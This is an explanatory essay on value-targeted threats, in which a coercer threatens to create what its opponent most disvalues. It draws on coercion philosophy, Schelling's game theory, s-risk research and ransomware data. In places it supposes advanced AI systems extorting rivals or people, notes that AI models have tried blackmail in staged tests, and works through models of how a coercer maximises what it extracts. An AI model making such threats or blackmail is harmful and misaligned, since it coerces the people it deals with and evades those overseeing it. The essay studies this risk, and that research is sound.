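# Value-Targeted Threats: Why a Coercer Might Threaten What Its Opponent Most Disvalues

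## What a value-targeted threat is

A value-targeted threat is a threat to bring about something the other side finds terrible, made to win a concession. The party making it doesn't have to want the harm. The idea belongs to a small literature on bargaining and conflict between powerful agents, mostly future artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It draws on the philosophy of coercion and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

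Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could reach a good future through trade. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who is bargaining with him, does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. If Bob gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

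### The parts of a threat

Alice, the coercer, makes a threat to influence Bob, the target. Either could be an AI system acting for a principal, the person or group it represents. Alice's demand is what she asks for, and the concession is what Bob gives up if he yields.

Economists describe what a party wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party likes more. A party unsure how things will turn out multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Alice's utility rises with the resources she controls and doesn't depend on what happens to animals. Bob's also rises with resources, since he can spend them on what he values, but it falls when anyone mistreats animals.

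Real people don't fit this model neatly. Tobias Baumann remarks in a footnote to *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an early essay on the subject, that most humans do not, strictly speaking, have a utility function. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also object on moral grounds that assigning each outcome a single number presupposes that every part of a life fits on one scale and that trading any part against any other is acceptable, which some Kantian philosophers deny. This objection matters here because Alice's threat works by making Bob weigh cruelty against money.

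Disvalue is anything the target considers worse than nothing happening at all. If Alice fills a shed with animals in pain, she creates disvalue for Bob, because he would rather the shed were empty. If she instead decides not to fund an animal sanctuary that Bob would have liked, he misses out on something good, but she hasn't created any disvalue.

Bob may doubt Alice's threat, because he can work out in advance that once he has refused, mistreating the animals would take money and effort and gain her nothing. A threat's credibility is the degree to which the target believes that refusing will bring the harm. Alice can make her threat more credible with a commitment, a step that binds her in advance to act in a certain way even if she would later prefer not to. She might sign a contract that ruins her if she backs down, or hand the decision to a machine that she cannot switch off. Moorhouse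 and MacAskill, like most writers on the subject, call a threat "executed" when the threatener does the threatened harm after the target has refused.

Baumann points out that the coercer's choice of threat also depends on its beliefs about the target's utility function, and that those beliefs may be wrong. If Alice doesn't know that Bob cares about animals, she has no reason to threaten them.

### Threats and offers

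A threat and an offer can have the same form, in which one party proposes to do something if, and only if, the other does something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion", which still frames the philosophical debate, distinguishes the two using a baseline of how things would normally go. Unlike an offer, a threat is a proposal to leave the recipient worse off than that baseline if they don't comply.

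The test compares the baseline with whichever of the proposal's two branches the recipient likes less. For a robber's victim, the worse branch is the one in which she keeps her valuables and the robber hurts her. Normally she would keep them and not be hurt, so the robber is making a threat. For a travel agent's customer, the worse branch is the one in which she keeps her money and gets no holiday. People normally get no holiday if they don't pay for one, so the agent is making an offer. For Bob, the worse branch is the one in which he keeps his resources and Alice mistreats the animals. Had Alice never approached him, he would have kept his resources and she would have left the animals alone, so she is threatening him.

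The test depends on knowing what would normally happen, which is sometimes unclear. In Nozick's own hard case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two baselines here. The owner is offering an improvement on what usually happens, but is making a threat when the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat. Some later philosophers thought this gave the recipient's wishes too much weight. Others wanted to rely on those wishes in every case, which oddly implies that an electricity company coerces customers when it cuts off those who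 do not pay, because customers would like free electricity.

Harry Frankfurt's objection, described in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), is that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, yet nobody would say the merchant had threatened them.

The same difficulty arises with Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice already runs a farm that treats animals badly because that is the cheapest way to run it, and she tells Bob she will reform it for a fee. The animals would have suffered whether or not Bob existed, and Bob may be glad of the chance to pay. Now suppose she built the farm only because she had heard that Bob would pay to close it. Her proposal looks the same to Bob, but it is now a threat, because the farm would not exist if she had not been trying to influence him. The baseline for value-targeted threats is therefore what would have happened if Alice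 had made no attempt to influence Bob. This baseline also gives the right answer for Frankfurt's merchant. A high price is still an offer, because if the merchant had proposed nothing, the customers would have kept their money and gone without the goods.

The philosopher David Zimmerman takes a related view, using the case of an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance to work. He holds that if the employer has been preventing the islander from building a boat, the offer should be compared with the life the islander could have had with the boat.

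The baseline of no influence has the awkward consequence that if the slave owner's beatings really have nothing to do with getting the slave to do anything, the proposal to skip one counts as an offer, however monstrous the beatings are. This is because the baseline classifies proposals by why the harm exists, not by whether the harm is wrong. It can also be hard for outsiders to apply, since only Alice may know her reasons for building the farm. Baumann, who would like AI systems to detect threats automatically, concedes that distinguishing them from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult.

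Nozick also held that coercion happens only when the target gives in, and most philosophers have agreed. On that usage, if Bob refuses, Alice has only attempted to coerce him. Other writers treat coercion as a technique that can succeed or fail. The second usage suits this subject better, because the animals suffer in exactly the cases where the threat fails.

### Taking, damaging and threatening

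Alice could also seize Bob's resources without Bob doing or deciding anything. Seizure falls under what Kiener calls physical coercion, which acts on a person's body. Volitional coercion instead arranges a person's situation so that they feel compelled to act. Nozick and most philosophers after him discussed only volitional coercion.

Alice could also threaten something Bob holds. For example, she could say she will burn down his warehouse or cut off his supplies unless he pays. This is an asset-targeted threat. It succeeds only if Bob cooperates, and it can destroy at most what he has.

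A value-targeted threat also needs Bob's cooperation, but the harm doesn't have to touch anything that belongs to him. The animals might be Alice's own, bred for the purpose in a place Bob could never reach. One act can be both kinds of threat. If Bob owns an animal sanctuary and Alice threatens to set fire to it with the animals inside, she is threatening his property and also threatening to create something he disvalues.

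Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy or withhold good things. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, they argue that for the same personal sacrifice, a coercer can usually gain more leverage by threatening to cause harm than by threatening to destroy, or not produce, a matching amount of good. They add that victims today have far fewer legal remedies against threats merely to withhold a benefit, so their ranking of the two dangers depends partly on how well the law restrains threats of harm.

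Existing law doesn't clearly prohibit value-targeted threats. Legal systems punish threats of violence and recognise duress, in which someone signs a contract because they had no reasonable alternative. Legal ideas of blackmail typically rest on harm or damage to the victim, so a threat to do something lawful to one's own animals fits them awkwardly. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that no legal system has yet drawn the line on coercion in a way that rules out threats against what people value, and they take this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

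### Suffering risks

The animals in the example could number a dozen or many billions. Writers on value-targeted threats mostly have the larger numbers in mind, and they use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, developed the concept. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing such outcomes. The Center has since changed its definition to suffering that would be significant relative to all expected future suffering.

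An s-risk differs from an existential risk, which threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion would be unhappy, so the future would remain overwhelmingly happy, and the event would be an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* cites factory farming as one development that plausibly caused a large share of all the suffering in history. People now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

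The guide divides s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks would be side effects of someone pursuing another goal, as factory farming is. Natural s-risks would arise without any agent, for example among wild animals on other planets. An agential s-risk is one that someone causes on purpose, and a value-targeted threat carried out on a large enough scale would be one of these. Sadists and avengers might cause suffering for its own sake, but AI systems in conflict might also create disvalue as a tactic, even if none of them wanted any harm done.

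### How the idea entered the field

In 2010, contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, debated whose values an extortionist could exploit. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld, then working at the Center, proposed a defence in unpublished work in 2016. He suggested giving an agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that is harmless if violated and draws threats away from what the agent cares about. Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, which the Center's blog carried in February 2018, and described threats to harm other agents as an important form of agential s-risk. In the Center's 2020 research agenda, Jesse Clifton suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI help, may be among the largest sources of expected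 suffering, meaning suffering weighted by its probability. The agenda cites the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of strategic threats in general.

That ranking is a judgement by people who work to prevent such suffering, and it is based on argument rather than observed cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in an overview of its work that some very smart people do not expect catastrophic conflict between highly intelligent systems, and it leaves its full argument for later.

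Little else has been published. Moorhouse and MacAskill list only Baumann's essay and the preface to Clifton's agenda as existing discussion, and they admit that they haven't looked deeply into the issue themselves, though they think it important. They explain that learning about threats can sometimes make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to spread their work. Baumann's point about beliefs shows one way this could happen. A coercer needs to know what the target disvalues, and could learn this from a published account of the target's deepest moral concerns. But because of this caution, few people outside a small circle have tested the published arguments, and nobody outside it can assess the ones its members keep private.

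## Why an AI might threaten instead of taking what it wants

Alice could take Bob's resources directly instead of threatening to mistreat animals. A threat gains her nothing unless it persuades Bob. Anyone who argues that advanced AI systems will make value-targeted threats therefore has to explain why such systems would ever prefer threats to seizure.

### Brute force and the power to hurt

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes two uses of military force. Brute force takes or holds something, as when an army occupies a province. The power to hurt causes pain or destroys what someone values, and gains nothing directly. Apart from sport and revenge, its only purpose is to influence someone's decisions.

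Brute force depends on relative strength, so a strong enough defence cancels it, but one side's power to hurt doesn't cancel the other's. If Alice and Bob can each hurt the other, Bob's ability to retaliate may make Alice less willing to start, but it doesn't reduce the pain she can cause him. The power to hurt also works best when held in reserve, whereas brute force has to be used. Schelling counts the occupation of Denmark in the Second World War as a success for violence because the threat of it made the Danes submit, even though the war left the country almost unharmed by European standards.

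A threat works only if the victim chooses to comply, so a coercer needs several things that a conqueror doesn't. The coercer must know what the victim values and fears. The victim must understand the demand and believe that complying will prevent the harm, because someone who expects to be harmed either way has no reason to comply. The two sides' interests also can't be completely opposed. If Alice enjoyed Bob's distress more than anything he could give her, she would just hurt him. Coercion is possible when Bob would rather make the concession than suffer the harm.

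A threat also requires a victim who can care about the harm threatened. A tank can push through traffic whatever the other drivers want, but someone edging into a junction in an ordinary car relies on the others to value their cars and their limbs. Schelling notes that edging in won't work against an unmanned vehicle.

Genghis Khan used both methods. Early in his career he killed the people he defeated because he thought they could never become friends of the victors. Later he made captives, including his enemies' children and elderly fathers, march in front of his army, where they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. Schelling calls hostages the purest form of the power to hurt. The animals in Alice's threat are also hostages, though she doesn't need to capture them from Bob.

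### When threatening pays better than taking

Strong defences favour threats over seizure. In the world wars, armies shielded the people behind them, so a country usually had to win before it could do decisive harm to enemy civilians. Nuclear weapons changed this. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted the Soviet Union could destroy people and buildings in Hawaii or New York, though nobody believed it could take either place from the United States. A missile still has to reach the enemy's country, but Alice can mistreat animals on her own land, where the defences Bob builds around his own possessions won't stop her.

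Threats are also more attractive when fighting would destroy the prize. A data centre is worth little after a bombardment, and a defender who expects to lose may wreck it before losing it. If Bob yields instead, he can hand it over in working order. Schelling thought it virtually impossible for the United States to conquer the Soviet Union and use its economic assets, except by threatening disaster to induce compliance.

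Distance may strongly affect whether an advanced AI threatens or invades. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. Over such distances, an invasion force can't arrive sooner than a radio message, and it takes far more resources to send. But distance also weakens threats, because Bob will find it hard to check whether Alice can do what she says, or whether she stopped after he gave in.

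The clearest case for threats is when the coercer wants something only the target can provide, such as work, a secret, a vote or a promise not to build a weapon. In Schelling's words, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." He gives the example of a police officer making an arrest, who can knock a man out but needs him conscious to walk to jail, and so applies a hold that hurts only when the man resists.

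The following invented example combines these conditions. Suppose Bob has 100 units of resources. If Alice attacks, the fighting destroys 40 of them, she has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 60, and she loses 15 units of her own whether or not she wins. Her average gain is 0.5 × 60 − 15 = 15 units. Suppose she could instead demand 30 units under threat, with a 70% chance that Bob yields. If he refuses, she carries out the threat and loses 5 units. Her average gain is then 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 5 = 19.5 units, so she does better by threatening.

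Now suppose Bob's defences decay, so that Alice wins 90% of the time, the fighting destroys only 10 units, and she loses 5 units by attacking. By attacking, she now gains 0.9 × 90 − 5 = 76 units on average. A threat with a 70% chance of success couldn't match that even if she demanded everything Bob has.

Seizure has other advantages. Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob's values, convince him that she is serious, or persuade him that she will stop once he complies. Seizure works even if Bob would never give in. It can also remove a future enemy, which was the young Genghis Khan's reason for killing the people he defeated. If Alice threatens Bob instead, he has a reason to use whatever he has left against her.

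### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs face the same choice between taking and threatening. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key the criminals hold. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some now skip encryption altogether. A hospital's appointment records are worth a great deal to the hospital but usually very little to a thief, so even after breaking into the hospital's systems, the gang earns nothing unless the hospital decides to pay.

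Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, analyse this decision by adapting a model of kidnapping that the game theorist Reinhard Selten devised. Their game has a criminal, a victim and six stages:

1. The criminal decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, both sides get zero.
2. The criminal demands a ransom, D.
3. The victim offers an amount, C, between zero and D.
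4. The criminal may destroy the files in anger at a low offer. The probability is a × (1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1. Offering the full ransom removes this risk, and offering nothing raises it to a.
5. If the files survive, the criminal either takes C and releases them, at some cost in dealing with the victim, or destroys them and gets no money.
6. The police catch the criminal with probability q. If they do, the victim gets the ransom back, but not any files that the criminal has destroyed.

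Losing the files costs the victim W. The criminal places no value on them at all.

The solution works backward from the end. At stage 5 the criminal prefers money to nothing, so the criminal returns the files for any offer that covers the cost of dealing with the victim. The victim knows this at stage 3 and would offer very little if there were no risk of the files being destroyed at stage 4. The victim weighs that risk against the money saved by offering less, and pays in full if the demand is at most a/(1+a) × W/(1−q). If the criminal demands more, the victim offers less than the demand, and the criminal is worse off on average. The best demand is therefore exactly that amount, and the criminal attacks only if it covers the costs and the expected punishment.

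Suppose the files are worth $900 to the victim, the police never catch anyone, and a is one half. The criminal's best demand is then $300. A victim who offers $250 has a one in twelve chance of losing the files and loses about $304 on average, slightly more than by paying in full. If the criminal demands $400, the victim's best reply is still to offer $250. The criminal then has a 19% chance of destroying the files and collects only about $203 on average.

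In this formula, if the victim has a backup, W is zero and so is the ransom. If the victim doesn't fear destruction at all, a is zero and the ransom is too, because a criminal who would accept any offer can't credibly insist on a large one. Even when a is close to 1 and there is no risk of capture, the criminal gets only about half of what the files are worth to the victim.

Cartwright and colleagues also consider a criminal who can take the money without returning the files. If this is more profitable, the victim expects it and doesn't pay, so attacking is pointless. Schelling said a coercer must assure the victim that complying will prevent the threatened harm. A gang that attacks many victims can do this by building a reputation for returning files.

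In the model every attacked victim pays, because the criminal knows exactly what the files are worth to each one, but real criminals have to guess. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, surveyed 149 people at a British university about how they valued their own files, and calculated that the most profitable single price was about £950. Only about 10% of victims would pay that much, but the criminals would make £99 per victim attacked. At £150 over 40% would pay, but the profit would fall to about £60 per victim. A coercer who doesn't know what each target would pay may therefore do best with a demand that most of them refuse. The sample was small and mostly young, but this reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

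Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 23% of the victims helped by Coveware, an incident response company, paid in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) gives the same figure for the first quarter of 2026. The rate then fell to a record low in the second quarter. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slightly higher rate for the third quarter, when nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment.

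Other firms' figures vary depending on whom they count. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026. Just under 21% of those clients paid (only about six), compared with 50% a year earlier, but their average payment was 34% higher. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that about 28% of victims paid in 2025.

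The highest figure, 48%, is from *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a report by Sophos, another security company. The figure covers only organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted, and these victims had the strongest reason to pay.

Refusals to pay haven't ended ransomware attacks. Gangs listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). When each attempt costs little, a low success rate is enough to keep attackers going.

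Victims refuse most often when the gang can only threaten to publish what it has stolen. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows a gang called CL0P through five campaigns of this kind. Coveware estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid in 2021, nearly 20% in early 2023 and about 2.5% later that year. It recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign. In 2025 CL0P stole sensitive data from organisations that mostly couldn't tell what it had taken. That should have made them easier to frighten, but the campaign was among CL0P's least successful.

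A victim who pays for a decryption key can test whether it works, but nobody can check a promise to delete stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that in 2024, police who broke up the LockBit gang found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Encryption doesn't always lead more victims to pay. In late 2025, about 25% of Coveware's data-theft clients paid, no lower than the rate among all its clients. Still, Coveware finds that business interruption is the strongest driver of payment.

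Alice would have the same problem as LockBit. Bob can see that she has his money, but he may have no way to check that she isn't secretly mistreating animals. If he can't check, he has less reason to pay.

The case for threatening also weakens when the thief can use the stolen goods directly. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* models gangs that can sell the files to someone else, and so can profit even if the victim doesn't pay. It finds that keeping backups and refusing to pay may then fail to remove the incentive to attack.

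Ransomware is mostly an asset-targeted threat, since it harms something the victim owns. It is good evidence that criminals turn to coercion when seizure alone earns them little, but weaker evidence about threats against a target's moral values, which a backup can't protect.

### An AI strong enough to take everything

The main objection to this argument is that a sufficiently powerful AI would not need to bargain. Sotala and Gloor note that earlier writing on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, mostly took the worst case to be human extinction caused by an AI indifferent to human survival. Such an AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, without needing anyone's consent or having any reason to care what they feared. Schelling accepts that a country with enough military force may not need to bargain, but adds that how much is enough depends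 on what the opponent has.

History doesn't fully support the objection, because strong parties have often coerced weak ones. Schelling writes that pure violence is most conspicuous between unequal powers, where nobody doubts who would win a battle. He cites the Greek soldier Xenophon, who served under a Persian leader in Asia Minor. The leader burned some villages to the ground, then sent prisoners into the hills to say that he would burn the other villages unless the inhabitants came down and submitted. He could already defeat their soldiers and occupy their land, but he wanted them to submit.

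This reply works less well for AI. Conquerors wanted something from living people, and an AI that could run its own factories and do its own research would want much less from them. It might need people while they still controlled its passwords, its permissions or its electricity, but it wouldn't yet be overwhelmingly strong then.

Even an AI that was sure to win might prefer demanding surrender to fighting, because fighting is wasteful. But it would be threatening force, and Bob would expect to lose his resources whether or not he agreed. Threatening to mistreat animals as well would gain Alice little. So the objection succeeds against one version of the worry, in which a single dominant AI makes value-targeted threats to extract resources from people who can't resist it.

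An AI may be unable to take what it wants from a rival of similar strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, is about conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society, and it draws on international relations as well as game theory. Two such systems could be in the position of the Cold War superpowers, each able to do the other terrible harm but unable to conquer it. Better defences would make seizure harder but wouldn't stop either system from using its own territory to create things the other disvalues.

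Threats also remain an option for weak parties who can still do harm. Schelling points out that Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s couldn't expel the British, but they could cause enough pain and fear to influence the decision to leave. In his 1966 preface, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), he observes that a house that takes several years of labour to build can burn down in an hour. Spanish and German police arrested three people when they shut down the ransomware gang KillSec in 2026, and Pogorelec reports that one was a suspected operator aged 16. AI models that have tried blackmail in staged tests were also in a weak position, since they could send messages but had little power to seize anything.

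The strong can try to disarm the weak instead of bargaining with them, as the police did with KillSec. In Algeria in the 1950s, French troops tried to destroy the nationalist fighters and keep them away from the people they were attacking, but the fighters lived among their victims and the French failed. An AI that could watch everyone and act anywhere might succeed, and would then have little to fear from weak coercers. But a weak coercer beyond its reach could still threaten the AI if the coercer could create something the AI disvalued.

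## What a threat costs each side

Five quantities describe the bargain between Alice and Bob. All are in units of resources, so they can be compared directly:

- c is what it costs Alice to carry out her threat.
- d is Bob's loss if she does.
- k is Bob's cost of conceding.
- g is what Alice gains if he concedes.
- p is Bob's estimate of the probability that refusing will bring the harm.

### When Bob gives in

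If Bob concedes, he loses k for certain. If he refuses, he loses d with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so his average loss is p × d. He does better by conceding when p × d is greater than k, or equivalently when p is greater than k/d. Bob's critical risk is k/d, the probability of harm at which refusing and conceding look equally bad to him.

Suppose Alice demands 10 of Bob's 100 units. If she threatens to destroy 12 units of his property, his critical risk is 10/12, so he pays only if he thinks she is more than 83% likely to do it. If she instead threatens to harm animals, and Bob considers that as bad as losing 200 units, his critical risk is 10/200, so he pays if he thinks she is more than 5% likely to do it.

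This way of analysing threats comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a 1959 lecture that the RAND Corporation later reprinted, sets up a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), from the same lecture series, applies the term "critical risk" to the Soviet Union's choice between launching a nuclear attack and waiting. Waiting corresponds to Bob's refusal, and striking first to his concession. Waiting has the best outcome if the United States never attacks and the worst if it does, while striking first has an outcome in between. With invented values of 0 for no war, −40 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, the Soviet critical risk is 40/100, or 40%. Ellsberg wanted this number to be high, because leaders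 with a low critical risk might attack in response to an ambiguous warning signal.

The condition assumes that conceding makes Bob safe. If he thinks Alice will still do the harm with probability r after he concedes, he concedes only when (p − r) × d is greater than k. If r is as high as p, he does not concede.

Bob's cost of conceding can also differ from the sum Alice demands. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, retells a bank robbery from December 1958. A woman put a glass of liquid on the counter with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it at the teller. The teller could have reasoned that throwing it would gain her nothing except a longer prison sentence, but he handed over the money because it wasn't his. When police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water. Because k was close to zero, even a weak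 threat was enough. Banks responded with locks and alarms that their staff could not override. An AI system that pays out of its principal's resources could be in the teller's position if it cares more about the threatened harm than about the money.

Carter (2011), in *The GOP*, describes another of Ellsberg's robbers, who threatened to set off a hand grenade unless a teller gave him $5,000. The teller paid. The robber then noticed more money and demanded the rest, and the teller refused. The grenade was as dangerous as before, but k had risen, so the teller would have paid again only if he had found the threat more believable.

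Paying can also hurt the target beyond the loss of the ransom, because it encourages others to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, gives the example of terrorists who capture an American journalist and demand $1 million. It argues that refusing might be better even if the threat is credible and the government values the journalist's life at much more than $1 million. If k is greater than d, the critical risk is above 100%, so the target refuses even when certain that the harm will follow. A government that publicly promises never to pay deliberately raises its own k, because paying would then damage its credibility.

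### What Alice risks

Carrying out her threat would leave Alice worse off than backing down would. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this part of the definition of a threat, so c must be greater than zero.

Suppose Alice has bound herself to carry out the threat whenever Bob refuses. She gains g if he concedes and loses c if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making when the probability that he concedes is greater than c/(c + g). If she demands 30 units and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, that probability must be greater than 5/35, or one in seven.

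Any positive c is a problem for a coercer who hasn't bound herself to carry out the threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, begins with a game in which the target knows the coercer's cost, so the threat isn't credible and the target refuses. Baumann then supposes that the target can't see what the coercer would gain or lose. A few coercers might benefit from carrying out the threat, for instance by building a fearsome reputation. In this version p is the probability of facing one of those coercers, and the target gives in when the demand is smaller than p × d.

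*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes how such a reputation can benefit an extorter. An extorter with twenty targets may even want one of them to resist, because punishing that one convinces the other nineteen to pay. If Alice demands 10 units from each target and carrying out one threat costs her 15, the nineteen payments bring in 190 units. With only one target, she would lose 15 units and gain nothing.

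Ellsberg's 1959 lecture lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what the rational choice would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler appeared irrational by actually being irrational. A forfeit is something the threatener loses by backing down. If Alice deposits 5 units with someone who will keep them unless she carries out her threat, she will prefer to carry it out whenever she would lose less than 5 units by doing so.

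Writers give different answers on whether a threat has to hurt its target more than it hurts the coercer. Slantchev (2014) argues in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a credible threat doesn't have to. Bob's condition doesn't include c, which affects him only through p. If Alice has bound herself so firmly that Bob is certain she will act, he will give up 5 units to avoid losing 20, even if she would lose 30 by acting. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that extortion works well only if d is much larger than c. The two claims are compatible, because a coercer can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would hurt the coercer more than the target, but few would choose to.

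In the essay's example, two people have $10,000 each, and one can press a button that destroys all the other's money at a personal cost of $500. The threatener demands $1,000. The target's critical risk is 10%, and the threat is worth making if the target gives in more than a third of the time. If the target also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's own, and is certain to press it in retaliation, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $2,500 and the target $11,000. The target's critical risk falls only to 9%, but the threat is now worth making only if the target gives in more than 71% of the time. Retaliation protects the target by raising c, the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, although it also makes the target slightly more willing to pay.

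### How much a threat can extract

A threat against property can extract only a limited amount. The worst Alice can do to Bob's property is destroy all 100 units. If he thinks it 50% likely that she will, his average loss from refusing is 50 units, so he won't pay more than that.

The figure depends on how Bob values money. If losing his last units would hurt him more than losing his first, he will pay more than 50 to avoid ruin. For example, if his utility is the square root of what he holds, 100 units give him a utility of 10, and a 50% risk of losing everything gives him an expected utility of 5. Keeping 25 units also gives him a utility of 5, so he would pay up to 75. But as long as he sees some chance that Alice will back down, he won't hand over everything, because then he would be ruined for certain.

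A threat against what Bob values doesn't have this ceiling. If he rates the mistreatment of the animals as a loss of 1,000 units and thinks it 50% likely, his average loss from refusing is 500 units. He would give up all 100 units he has to prevent it, and would do so at any probability above 10%.

Bob can rate a harm at 1,000 even though he has only 100 units, because the rating describes the gambles he would accept, not how much he could give up to prevent the harm. A rating of 1,000 means that he thinks a 10% risk of the harm is exactly as bad as losing all 100 units for certain. Ellsberg's 1960 paper uses utilities in this sense, which comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

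Alice can therefore extract at most what Bob owns. The harm she can threaten is limited by how much she can spend and how strongly Bob cares about what she spends it on. Suppose Bob owns 100 units and rates the harm from each unit Alice spends on cruelty at 200. By spending 5 units, she could create a harm of 1,000. If Bob thinks there is a 50% chance she will carry out her threat, she can demand everything he owns by threatening to spend just over 1 unit. She doesn't need to be as rich as Bob, and his wealth doesn't limit the harm. The figure of 200 is invented, and the real one would depend partly on the physical resources needed to create suffering.

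This argument also assumes that Bob can't haggle. In John Nash's model of bargaining, the two sides would settle on a figure between nothing and the most Bob would pay.

### Bad enough or worst

Alice only needs to threaten a harm large enough to make p × d greater than k. A larger harm gets her nothing more for the same demand, and she may have to use more resources to carry it out. Her best choice is usually the harm Bob disvalues most per unit of resources she uses, which may not be the worst thing he can imagine. If the worst thing he can imagine would take a planet's worth of resources to create, while ordinary factory farming would horrify him and take far fewer, she will threaten him with factory farming.

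A larger harm does help her when Bob doubts she will act. If he thinks she is only 1% likely to act, she needs to threaten a harm of more than 1,000 units to extract 10. A larger harm can also help when she doesn't know what he believes. Suppose she demands 10 units and has bound herself to carry out whatever she threatens. She thinks four cases are equally likely: Bob believes she is 50% likely to act, 10% likely, or 1% likely, or he has resolved never to give in. Her average gain then depends on how much she must give up to create the harm.

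| Harm threatened (units) | Chance that Bob pays | Alice's average gain if 100 units of harm cost her 1 | Alice's average gain if 100 units of harm cost her 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 20 | 25% | 2.35 | 2.2 |
| Just over 100 | 50% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Just over 1,000 | 75% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The coercer does best with the largest threat when harming Bob takes few resources, and with the middle one when it takes twice as many. Bob refuses the largest threat least often, but he loses the most from it on average, because a 25% chance of losing 1,000 units is worse than a 50% chance of losing 100.

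Repeated demands also require Alice to threaten a larger harm. If Bob expects her to come back nine more times for another 10 units, starting to pay will cost him 100 units in total, and a harm bad enough to make him pay once may not make him pay ten times. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) study an aggressor who can't promise to stop making demands. They find that a single large payment rarely secures peace, because the aggressor has as much reason to make threats afterwards as before. Smaller, regular payments can work, because the aggressor would lose the later ones by attacking. Some medieval cities paid their stronger neighbours every year for this reason.

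Schwarz and Sonin also find that a threat is far more powerful if the aggressor can carry it out in small steps rather than all at once. Suppose Alice could mistreat the animals only all at once. If Bob refused to pay, carrying out the threat would cost her 5 units and leave her with nothing more to threaten, so she would back down. Now suppose she can do it in small steps, each costing her 0.05 units and causing harm that Bob rates at 10. After one step, Bob has seen that she acts when he refuses, and she can still threaten nearly all of the harm. The step is worth taking if it makes him slightly more likely to pay next time.

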